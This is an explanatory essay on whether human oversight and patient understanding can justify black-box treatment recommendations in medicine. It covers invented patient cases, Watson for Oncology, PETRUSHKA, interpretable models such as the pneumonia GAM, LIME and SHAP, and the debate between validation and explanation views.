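# Keeping humans in the loop in medical AI: can a patient's understanding make a black-box recommendation acceptable?

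## What a black-box recommendation is and where the patient and clinician come in

Medical AI includes software that finds disease in scans, estimates how a patient will fare, or recommends a treatment. Some of these systems run on models that nobody, including their developers, can follow from input to output. The common safeguard is to keep a human in the loop, so that the software only recommends and a person accepts or rejects the recommendation. How much this protects a patient depends on what that person can check, and people disagree about what a person needs to be able to check.

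*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* (Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented patient, Alice, who has advanced cancer and whose doctors give her months to live. She wants to be there for the birth of her granddaughter, who is due in about six months. Her physician, Bob, enters her details into a program trained to maximise quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how good the health in them is. The program recommends palliative care, which eases symptoms without trying to hold back the cancer. Bob would have chosen chemotherapy, and he cannot tell Alice why the program's recommendation differs from his because nobody knows. He nevertheless recommends palliative care, because he knows of studies in which the program's recommendations led, on average, to better outcomes than physicians' unaided judgment.

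The program's target and Alice's aim could favor different treatments. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that palliative care would give her four months at a health weight of 0.8, and chemotherapy eight months at 0.35. Palliative care then yields 4/12 × 0.8, or about 0.27 QALYs, and chemotherapy yields 8/12 × 0.35, or about 0.23. Palliative care scores higher, even though Alice would die two months before the birth.

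But chemotherapy might cause her such severe discomfort that she would not want it even for the sake of the birth, or it might not keep her alive for six months anyway. In either case she might choose palliative care, and Bob's screen looks the same whichever situation she is in.

### What makes a model a black box

A black-box model is one in which people cannot follow how the input leads to the output, even when they can inspect the model's parts. The standard example is a neural network, which passes its input through layers of simple arithmetic governed by adjustable numbers (parameters). Developers supply past cases with the correct answers, and a training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters by adjusting them until the outputs match the answers well. For Alice's program, the correct answer for each past patient was the treatment that maximised QALYs.

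*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) borrows a distinction from Anders Søgaard between training opacity and inference opacity. A model has training opacity when experts cannot say how the training data produced its parameters. This happens because training is very sensitive to small changes in the data, even to the order of the cases. A model has inference opacity when experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output. This happens because a diagnostic model may have millions of parameters, far more than a person can hold in mind. Bob's problem is inference opacity, since even a complete history of how the program was developed would not tell him why Alice's record leads it to recommend palliative care.

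Muralidharan and colleagues make the stronger claim that information about the function from inputs to outputs is not available. That seems too strong for a neural network, since its owners can print out every parameter, but they lack an account short enough for a person to use. This problem is different from secrecy. A company may hide a simple model to protect its business, and disclosing it would solve that problem, but disclosing a few million parameters would not help Bob.

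Bob knows that the program's developers trained it to maximise QALYs, but this doesn't tell him how it chooses a treatment. Tests on new patients can show that the recommended treatment usually maximises QALYs, but not that the model estimates the QALYs for each option and picks the largest. It may instead use some other pattern that correlates with high QALYs in most patients. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a case of this sort. A model from Mount Sinai hospital separated high-risk from lower-risk patients very well on X-ray images but did badly at other hospitals, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive-care patients.

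So when Bob disagrees with the program's recommendation, he can't tell whether he or the recommendation is wrong. He may know something about Alice that is missing from her record, or the recommendation may reflect a real pattern that he has overlooked. Hatherley and colleagues call this the reconciliation problem and list it among the ethical difficulties of black-box systems.

### Predictions and recommendations

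How long Alice would live with chemotherapy is a question of fact, even if the answer is uncertain. Whether she should have it also depends on what she wants from the time she has. Muralidharan and colleagues illustrate this with two equally ill cancer patients, Hal and Sal, who have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each of them six more months, with significant suffering. Hal has settled his affairs and has no event to wait for, while Sal's daughter will give birth in six months. The prediction is the same for both, but chemotherapy is plausibly good for Sal and bad for Hal.

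A treatment recommendation therefore contains both a prediction and a weighing of outcomes, even if nobody has written the weighing down. In Alice's case, the choice of QALYs as the target determines how the program weighs outcomes. A QALY total counts a month before the birth and a month after it equally if her health is the same in both.

AI could be limited to predictions, leaving the weighing to people. Muralidharan and colleagues answer that developers already build systems that recommend treatments and are unlikely to stop. They add that someone should also understand why a purely factual output meets the proper standards, but they do not pursue that argument.

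### What consent and shared decisions ask of the patient

Informed consent is a patient's voluntary agreement to treatment after hearing what matters to the decision. Alice would usually hear her diagnosis, what palliative care and chemotherapy would each involve, and the risks of both. Bob can tell her all this from ordinary medical knowledge. This leaves open whether she must also understand something about the program.

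Amann and colleagues think the doctor must explain the program to the patient, up to a point. They compare it to a magnetic resonance scan, where the patient need not know every detail but the doctor has to explain the core principles and especially the risks. They think a doctor cannot explain an opaque system in the same way, but can at least describe its inputs, its outputs, and how it learned from examples. They leave it to legislators to decide how much of this doctors must tell patients.

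*Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression* (Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues, 2025) describes shared decision-making as a process in which patients, their carers and health providers work together towards a joint decision. The doctor brings medical knowledge and the patient brings her values. Versions differ in how much the doctor may steer the decision. Muralidharan and colleagues infer from shared decision-making that the patient should understand why the treatment fits her values, partly because the decision concerns her body and partly because patients who understand a treatment are more likely to keep to it.

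Alice could meet the usual standard of consent without meeting this one. She might know the risks of both treatments and accept palliative care because Bob recommends it, without understanding how it relates to her hope of seeing the birth.

### The jobs of a person in the loop

"Human in the loop" covers several jobs, which do not all fall to the same person. Bob has to check the medical facts: whether the record is right, and whether the recommended treatment makes sense for this cancer at this stage. Alice is the authority on whether the treatment fits her values, though Bob may have to help her see what is at stake. Somebody has to answer for the result, and Amann and colleagues left it to the courts to settle how liability falls on a doctor who follows or overrules a system's advice. Somebody must also be able to stop the treatment, which Bob can do by declining to recommend it and Alice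 by refusing it.

The black box makes some of these jobs harder than others. Alice can refuse palliative care without understanding the program, and Bob can sign for a decision without knowing how it was reached. The two checks are much harder to carry out. Bob can look over the inputs and ask whether the output is plausible, but he has no reasons to compare with the facts, and Alice has none to compare with her priorities. According to Muralidharan and colleagues, this leaves Bob to judge the recommendation by what he already knew, which amounts to ignoring the program. A hospital could therefore have a person in the loop who signs every decision and can halt any of them but cannot tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

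### Watson for Oncology

The best-known real system of this kind was IBM's Watson for Oncology, which went into commercial use in 2015. Hospital staff entered a cancer patient's details, and Watson sorted the possible treatments into recommended (green), for consideration (orange) and not recommended (red). A 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, carried in Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, found that these rankings came from a couple of dozen physicians at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. They trained Watson on which treatments they preferred for which patients, not on whether patients had lived or died. In one session, they had to assign colours to treatments for bladder cancer that had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, although they had very little evidence to go on.

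Watson also displayed published studies in support of its recommendations, but the recommendations did not come from those studies. Some users did not know this. The head of thoracic oncology at a Florida hospital told STAT that his team described Watson to patients as "a worldwide consultation".

Researchers mostly tested Watson by counting how often it matched the choices of local doctors. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) found agreement in 81.52% of 1,807 cases when matches with either the green or the orange group counted, and in 52.74% of 2,463 cases when only green counted. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* (Wu, Aseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of Watson and found rates from 23.2% to 95.83%. These rates are weak evidence of quality, since Watson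 and the doctors can agree and both be wrong. The reasons for disagreement are more informative. *Artificial intelligence for strengthening healthcare systems in low- and middle-income countries*, a review of the research, lists cases in which the suggested treatment was unavailable or too expensive, or seemed too aggressive or inconvenient for the patient. Several of these are objections to how Watson's trainers weighed the benefits and drawbacks of treatments, and a more accurate forecast of survival would not have resolved them.

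Fortune (2018) relayed a further STAT report on IBM documents that gave examples of "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. No patients came to harm, and IBM disputed the account. Sources differ on how Watson ended. Duwe, Mercier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations*, write that IBM discontinued it on January 7, 2022, while *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that it passed to a private equity firm when IBM sold its health business that year. Either way, Muralidharan and colleagues' 2024 description of Watson as a system in current use was out of date.

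Watson was also probably not a black box in the sense that matters for Alice. Duwe and colleagues call it one because it could not justify its decisions. Wu and colleagues classify it as a system based on expert-curated knowledge, with only limited machine learning. Its users could not see where a ranking came from, but the doctors who had trained it could often have told them.

### Systems on trial in 2026

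Some current systems that recommend treatments are transparent. Wu and colleagues found eight studies of programs that follow decision trees, and a doctor could trace most of these programs step by step through the published guidelines. One of the programs matched specialists' decisions in 99% of 1,873 prostate cancer cases. Other systems contain models that nobody can trace in this way.

PETRUSHKA, a University of Oxford tool for choosing an antidepressant, is partly of that sort, and its design makes the step from prediction to recommendation unusually easy to see. As Ostinelli and colleagues describe it, the tool first predicts how severe a patient's symptoms would be after eight weeks on the common drug fluoxetine, using a statistical model combined with a neural network and the records of 187,757 patients in England. It then adds the expected difference between fluoxetine and each other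 drug, which the developers estimated from 130 trials with about 40,000 participants. Similar calculations give the chance that the patient will stop taking the drug and the chance of particular side effects.

So far these are all predictions. To rank the drugs, the first version of the tool gives a one-third weight each to efficacy, the likelihood of staying on the drug, and side effects. The patient's preferences enter the ranking when she indicates which side effects would bother her most. The developers chose the equal weights, and a patient who would put up with almost any side effect to get better might well want different ones.

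The clinician and patient use PETRUSHKA together during the consultation, and its ranked list is meant to inform their discussion. The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026) reports on a randomised trial at 47 sites in Brazil, Canada and the UK. Patients in the PETRUSHKA group were around 40% less likely to stop their antidepressant in the first eight weeks than patients under usual care. Their symptoms had also improved more by 24 weeks, although ReachMD, a news site for physicians, notes that a good deal of data was missing by then. Because the trial compared the whole package with usual care, we cannot tell how much of the benefit came from the predictions and how much from a structured conversation about side effects.

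MPost's *Oxford Pilots TrustedMDT* (2026) describes TrustedMDT as a set of AI agents that summarise a cancer patient's records, stage the disease and draft a treatment plan for the hospital meeting at which radiologists, pathologists, surgeons and oncologists decide on treatment. The pilot uses anonymised cases and simulated meetings. The specialists can review the rationale for the draft, and they still make the decision. In practice they may have too little time for this review, as UK teams often discuss a patient for less than two minutes. MPost does not list the patient among those at the meeting, so any check against her values has to happen before or after it.

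Suppose Bob never finds out why the program recommended palliative care. Could he and Alice still have good enough grounds to accept or reject the recommendation? Some writers say no, and want doctors and patients to be able to understand how the model itself works. Others would trust the program's record if good studies show that patients do better when doctors act on its advice. Muralidharan and colleagues would give Alice a justification that she and Bob can check against the facts and her values, whether or not the model used those reasons. They sketch a hypothetical design, Justifiable AI, to supply it. One could also rely on the clinician and say that Alice needs no more insight into the program than she has into Bob's other tools, so long as he has reviewed its advice and stands behind it.

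## The view that doctor and patient must be able to follow the model

Bob cannot tell Alice why the program favours palliative care, and on one view he therefore should not rely on it. Bjerring and Busch (2021) defend this view in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*. They assume that future systems will be more accurate and better informed than any doctor, and they accept that doctors will then have a duty, other things being equal, to follow such systems, much as a general practitioner follows a specialist. But they argue that a doctor who does this can no longer practise patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate on it together.

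They illustrate the problem with Mary, an invented patient with an aggressive and poorly understood breast cancer. A neural network ranks removing both breasts far above chemotherapy and hormone treatment. Mary would much prefer the hormone treatment. Her doctor can describe the side effects of each option, and the two of them can discuss her values and even reject the top-ranked treatment. But he cannot tell her why the hormone treatment scored so low, which she needs to know to judge whether to insist on that treatment.

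The philosopher Alex John London objects that medicine has always been partly opaque. Doctors prescribe lithium, for example, although nobody can explain why it works. Bjerring and Busch answer that the doctor still knows who took part in such a drug's trials and how large the effect was. A network, by contrast, may combine hundreds of variables, such as coffee consumption and holidays in Italy, into a pattern that makes no sense to anyone. This answer is only partly convincing, because researchers can also run a trial of a black-box program, which would give Mary's doctor the same kind of facts about it. Mary would not learn from the trial why the hormone treatment scored low for her, but patients rarely learn from drug trials why a drug should work for them in particular.

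Chan (2023) argues in *Black-box assisted medical decisions* that doctors have a duty to advise, and that passing on an output without understanding the reasons for it does not fulfil that duty. Like Muralidharan and colleagues, Chan expects explanations to help patients keep to a treatment. Chan adds that a doctor who roughly understands how the treatment helps can relieve its side effects without making it less effective.

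Chan allows two exceptions. The first is for patients in a desperate situation, when the possible benefits clearly outweigh the loss in care. The second lets a doctor use the AI as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker. The AI raises an option that the doctor had overlooked, and he can then confirm for himself that it is a good one. This would let Bob benefit from some of the program's recommendations, but not from those that are right for reasons no doctor can see, which is where a program that outperformed doctors would be most valuable. Since Bob cannot confirm the case for palliative care, Chan would let him either keep recommending chemotherapy or tell Alice about the disagreement and let her decide, unless her prognosis is poor enough for the first exception to apply.

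Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to avoid the problem by building interpretable models, which are kept to a form people can read, such as a few if-then rules or a sum of separate effects. Users can then see what a model leaves out. Rudin contrasts this with COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS leaves out how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. It also needs more than 130 entries per person, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, most forms will contain an error. A three-rule model that uses only age and past crimes predicts new arrests about as well as COMPAS.

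A chapter of Hatherley's *Data over dialogue* (2023), written with Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, defends interpretable models in medicine even where they are less accurate. An accurate output helps a patient only if people use it well, and a doctor who cannot make sense of a correct recommendation may, for instance, ignore it. A less accurate model that doctors can interpret could therefore lead to better health. Only trials that compare the two kinds of model in use could establish whether it does.

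### The pneumonia model

The best evidence for this view comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted features. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

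The researchers also tried a program that learned readable rules. It was less accurate, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatics in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Without that care their risk is much higher, so a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

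The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same pattern, that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to correct this, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women, for example, had also received aggressive treatment, and the networks rated them as low-risk too. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had learned the pattern too, but in which they could simply change the weight on asthma.

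More testing on past patients would not have exposed the error, because the asthmatics in those records had also survived. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that such a model, uncorrected, suits a health insurer, which wants to know who will die under the usual care. The model needs correcting before doctors use it to choose the care.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features for each. They used a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate effect for each feature, and extended it with effects for some pairs of features:

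g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature xⱼ, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of features, and people can view it as a heat map. The function g converts the probability to log odds, a scale on which the effects add up. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point on this scale, which, with no other effects, raises a patient's risk from the baseline of about 10% to at least about 23%.

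The asthma pattern was easy to see in this model, and Caruana and colleagues could repair it by deleting the asthma term or redrawing its graph. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, which nobody had noticed in the 1990s. They suspect the same cause, since such patients may get care earlier. Even with a readable model, someone with medical knowledge has to recognise that a pattern is wrong, and a harmful pattern that looked plausible could escape notice.

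### LIME and SHAP

For some tasks, developers may not find a simple model that performs well. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) note in *Justifiability and AI* that interpretable models are difficult to build for text and images. Developers then usually fall back on a post-hoc explanation, which approximates the black-box model after it has produced its output.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced one of the best-known methods, LIME. In their illustration, a model predicts that a patient has the flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. It arrives at such a list as follows:

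1. It describes the patient by simple features that are either present or absent.
2. It makes many altered copies of this description by randomly switching features off.
3. It runs the black-box model on each copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the real patient.
5. It fits a linear model with only a few features to the recorded outputs, so that errors on the closest copies count most.

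In symbols, the explanation for a patient x is

ξ(x) = argmin [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ], taken over all g in G,

where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The black-box model is f, and g is a candidate from a family G of simple models. Each z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of ones and zeros. L is the weighted squared difference between the outputs of the two models. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the real patient and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(g) penalises complexity, and Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite when g uses more than a set number of features.

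The list holds only for patients close to x. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu compare it to a straight line that touches a curve at one point and departs from it elsewhere. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the random copies also add uncertainty, so a second run may produce a somewhat different list.

SHAP, another widely used method, relies on Shapley values, a way from game theory to divide a joint result among the people who contributed to it. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu explain them with a shared taxi. Suppose the passengers are Carla and Dan, and Carla has the better customer rating. If she books first, the ride costs $10, and Dan adds another $10 when he joins. If Dan books first, it costs $15, and Carla adds $5. The total is $20 either way. Each person's Shapley value is the average amount they add across the possible orders, so Carla's share is (10 + 5)/2 = $7.50 and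 Dan's is (10 + 15)/2 = $12.50.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply this to models by treating the features as passengers and the prediction as the fare. Their method, SHAP, starts from the average prediction for all patients and adds what is known about this patient one feature at a time. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the average predicted risk of death is 11%. Adding the patient's age, 80, raises it to 20%, and adding her asthma then lowers it to 14%. In the other order, asthma lowers the risk from 11% to 9%, and age raises it to 14%. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders, so age gets (9 + 5)/2 = +7 percentage points and asthma gets (−6 − 2)/2 = −4, and 11 + 7 − 4 gives the prediction of 14%.

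For any number of features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ].

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i. The term f(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known, and the fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly those features come before i. The 46 features of the pneumonia data would give about 35 trillion subsets for each feature, so in practice SHAP programs approximate the sum. They often assume that the features are independent, which can mean running the model on combinations of values that no real patient has.

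The pneumonia researchers might well have noticed the problem in their neural networks from a SHAP list that showed asthma at −4 points. The case is therefore strong evidence that somebody should look for such patterns, but it gives less support to the claim that only an interpretable model can reveal them.

### Whether such explanations give understanding

According to Rudin, "Explanations must be wrong" at least some of the time. If an explanation matched the black-box model everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the model. Rudin also shows that an explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still misstate the reasons for them. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data on reoffending. A model built to explain COMPAS could therefore reproduce most of its outputs from race, and attribute a man's high-risk score to his being black, even if COMPAS doesn't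 use race.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues say that post-hoc explanations give users "ersatz understanding". Users believe they understand the black-box model better, although the reasons they have read may have nothing to do with how it works. Changing a few pixels in a scan can also produce a quite different explanation, which would give a doctor good reason to doubt the method. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam warn that such failures cause problems for decisions about individual patients. Both groups want regulators and hospitals to test the models rigorously rather than insist on explanations, and neither concludes that medicine should give up black-box models in general.

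Hatherley and Bjerring, who had defended parts of the case against black boxes, later joined Munch in replying to these critics. Hatherley and colleagues concede a good deal, including a finding that post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models. But they argue that an approximation of a model can still give functional understanding, a grasp of how the model behaves. They cite an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. They add that scientists also learn from idealised models that are literally false. Studies of whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions have had mixed results.

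Functional understanding seems real and useful. If Bob could predict that the program would switch to chemotherapy for a slightly fitter patient, he could check whether Alice's record understates her fitness. He may not need LIME or SHAP for this. Babic, Gerke and colleagues suggest letting users request outputs for altered inputs, so Bob could change the entry for her fitness and see how the program actually behaves, though only for the changes he tried. With either method, he would still not know whether the pattern he found was medically sound, as in the asthma example.

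### The price in accuracy

Doctors and patients would have little reason to accept black-box models if interpretable ones were equally accurate. Rudin calls it a myth that interpretability must reduce accuracy, particularly for tables of meaningful features such as age and blood pressure. The results of Caruana and colleagues support this. On the pneumonia data, their interpretable model reached an AUC of 0.857, while two less interpretable methods reached 0.846 and 0.849. On a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it reached 0.7833, against 0.7835 for the best of the less interpretable methods.

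More recent work supports this, with some qualifications. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but do worse when the outcome depends on many features acting together. It also notes that boosted decision trees, which combine many trees and are harder to read than a single tree, generally beat neural networks on tabular data, so they are the tougher comparison for a readable model. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds that keeping an additive model simple enough to read may itself reduce accuracy.

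Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. They did not test black-box models, so their results cannot show the size of any trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though they cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against one. For predictions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient will die, no method was consistently best, and they found no reliable way to tell in advance which would suit a dataset. Developers who find one interpretable model inaccurate should therefore try others before settling for a black box.

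A trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is much more likely with scans, genetic sequences and free text. Babic, Gerke and colleagues would accept a black-box model that detects abnormal heart rhythms better than an interpretable one. For deciding which patients get a scarce dialysis machine, they would still prefer an interpretable model, even a less accurate one, because people should be able to see the rules that decide whether they get it. Of the systems on trial in 2026, PETRUSHKA draws on patient records and might well work with an interpretable model. It is harder to imagine such a model working for TrustedMDT, which has to summarise a patient's whole record.

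### What the patient would have to follow

Few patients could follow even the interpretable models. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, and the hospital readmissions model has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues make the readmissions model manageable by sorting its terms by how much each adds to a particular patient's risk, but they expect a medical expert to read the result. Ribeiro and colleagues think lay people may be comfortable with a small number of weighted features.

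The philosophers ask less of patients than "follow the model" suggests. Chan requires the doctor to grasp the reasons and answer the patient's questions about them. Bjerring and Busch want Mary, the patient in their example, to have a reasonably informative explanation of why one treatment should work much better than another. They also accept that a doctor may use a blood test he does not understand, as long as some expert does, and it would be odd to hold Mary to a higher standard than her doctor.

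The patient's role would then be to understand which facts about her determined the recommendation, so that she can correct them or add any that are missing. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability cannot accommodate patients' interests, and Alice's case suggests one reason. If the program has no entry for her granddaughter's birth, even a completely accurate list of what influenced the recommendation will not mention it.

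An interpretable program could still help Alice. Suppose it displayed the made-up forecasts from earlier, four months of life with palliative care and eight with chemotherapy. She would need these forecasts and some idea of how uncertain they are to see that she would probably miss the birth if she followed the recommendation. She would not need to know how the program calculated them, but on this view Bob would, because he has to judge whether they hold for a patient like her.

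## The view that proven reliability is enough

Another view is that Bob may rely on the program's record without knowing how the program works. Sune Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. On this view, a clinician is justified in using a black-box model's output if the model has passed safety and reliability tests like those required for drugs and medical devices. On the rival Explanation View, the clinician must also have a post-hoc explanation of why the model produced that output. Holm sides with the Explanation View for decisions that doctor and patient share, but he allows that a doctor may sometimes defer to a model simply because it is well validated.

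### Aspirin and lithium

As part of a longer argument for putting tests before explanations, London remarks that doctors prescribe lithium, a mood stabiliser, without knowing why it works. Doctors also prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They were entitled to prescribe both because trials and long experience showed that the drugs worked.

Medical theories have a worse record. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they theorized that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. In one trial of people at high risk of lung cancer, those taking beta-carotene and retinol were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than the comparison group, so the researchers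 stopped the trial early.

London adds that doctors' own judgment is often opaque. Few patients closely match the people in a trial, so a doctor adjusts for age or other illnesses in ways she may be unable to explain and nobody has tested. Researchers can at least measure a program's accuracy and improve it. London therefore thinks that a general preference for simpler, less accurate models would lead to more deaths, unless those models benefit patients in some other way that makes up for the lower accuracy.

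The pneumonia model correctly predicted that asthmatics would die less often under usual care. On this account, the mistake would be to use it to decide whom to send home, a task nobody had tested it for. London wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks for which researchers have validated it, and wants trials comparing it with usual care before doctors adopt it.

This is a good principle, but somebody has to notice that the two tasks differ. The pneumonia researchers noticed because they could read the rule about asthma. A trial of the model in use might also have exposed the problem, but only after some asthmatics had gone home without the care they needed.

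### Computational reliabilism

*Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) gives the Validation View a philosophical basis. It starts from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, a person can be justified in believing what she sees without knowing how her eyes work. Computational reliabilism extends this to software. Durán and Jongsma imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Hospital staff are justified in trusting a dose if dose-AI is reliable, even though none of them can follow the calculation.

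A run of correct answers does not make a program reliable, because it could be luck. The next result from a reliable process is more likely to be right than the next result from a process that has merely been lucky so far. To tell the two apart, Durán and Jongsma use four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Verification and validation: developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
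- Robustness analysis: they check whether a result reflects the core of the model or only some simplification in it.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations: they ask how well the methods used to build the program have worked before.
- Expert knowledge: specialists judge the program and its results.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, explains why accuracy alone is not enough. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photos to separate criminals from other people by their faces. It did this very well, with an AUC of 0.954. Durán denies that this accuracy justifies believing that a man is a criminal because of his face. Criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, which the network ignored. Durán therefore also asks whether a program fits with established science, and whether scientists and the public have had a chance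 to test and dispute its results.

These additions make the theory more plausible but harder to apply. Durán does not rank the indicators or say how many a program must satisfy. Durán and Jongsma confirm in *Response to our reviewers* (2021) that the indicators have no fixed hierarchy and support different degrees of trust. Bob would still have to decide how much trust is enough to act on.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't substitute for proven reliability. A post-hoc explanation comes from another program, which the doctor has no more reason to trust than the first. This is a fair point against methods such as LIME and SHAP, which also need testing before doctors can trust them. It is much weaker against an interpretable model, such as the later pneumonia model, because doctors can read the model itself.

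### What this view asks of consent

A patient can validly consent to lithium without hearing how it works. She needs to know its risks, likely benefits and alternatives. Supporters of the Validation View think she needs to know nothing more when a program recommends the drug. Durán and Jongsma write that doctors must be able to explain what the recommended treatments would mean for the patient, but need not explain the algorithm. Mishra, in *Black-box AI in Medicine*, likewise argues that doctors and patients can make decisions together without an explanation of the model.

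Critics worry that a program that ranks treatments by survival will override the preferences of patients who care more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma reply that this threat comes from offering too few choices, not from opacity. They want programs to list several suitable treatments, and the doctor or the program to add the risks and side effects of each, so that the patient can choose by her own values.

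This would help Alice, who could see that the list ranks chemotherapy below palliative care. Bob can already tell her the risks of both, but the benefits are harder to state. The program's record shows that patients who followed its advice gained more QALYs on average, but Alice wants to know how likely she is to live another six months with each treatment. Unless the program or another source supplies that figure, she lacks information that even the traditional standard of consent requires. Whether Bob must also warn her about the program's errors is a separate question.

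### How a program differs from a drug

A drug trial measures the effect of a fixed substance in a defined population. Doctors then have to judge whether a new patient is enough like the people in the trial. They have to make the same judgment with a program, but several things make it harder.

Errors can cluster in one group of patients. Suppose, with made-up figures, that doctors choose the best treatment for 90% of all patients. A program does so for 95% of the 900 patients in a large group and for 60% of the 100 patients in a small one. The program is right for 915 of the 1,000 patients and the doctors for 900, so a trial could favour the program even though it does far worse for the small group.

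Drugs can also fail in subgroups, but doctors often have some idea which ones. For instance, they know that the kidneys clear lithium, so they take care with patients whose kidneys work poorly. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025), a review of 34 papers, quotes a critic who objects to the comparison with lithium for a similar reason. The critic argues that a doctor knows which factors led her to prescribe lithium and can ask whether the trials included enough patients like hers. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can equally compare her patient with the people in a model's training data.

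That answer works only if developers publish the data and somebody recorded the relevant difference. Developers often don't publish enough. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 691 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by 2023, and found demographic details of the people studied for only 31.

A model that works well in one setting can also fail in another. One critic in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development. In a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen reply that such failures come from the quality of the model and its data, and that an explanation would not prevent them. They are probably right about this case, but it is still a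 reason not to treat one successful trial as proof that a model will work in every hospital.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, imagine how a model could become unreliable without being changed. A toxic factory raises the risk of severe cancer in one neighbourhood, so when a scan is unclear, the model rightly favours a diagnosis of severe cancer for people who live there. The factory then closes and the risk falls, but the model still favours that diagnosis. Surgeons remove tumours that would never have caused harm, and because the patients do well afterwards, the operations look successful. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials could reveal this overtreatment. A trial done before the factory closed would not reveal it, so researchers would have to repeat the trial.

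Aspirin also stays the same after its trial, while developers can change a program at any time. Readers of an AI trial often cannot tell which version it tested. Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, examined 74 reports of medical trials of generative AI, mostly systems that write text. Only 17 gave full details of the version used. A similar gap in a drug trial report would leave doctors unsure which formulation the patients took.

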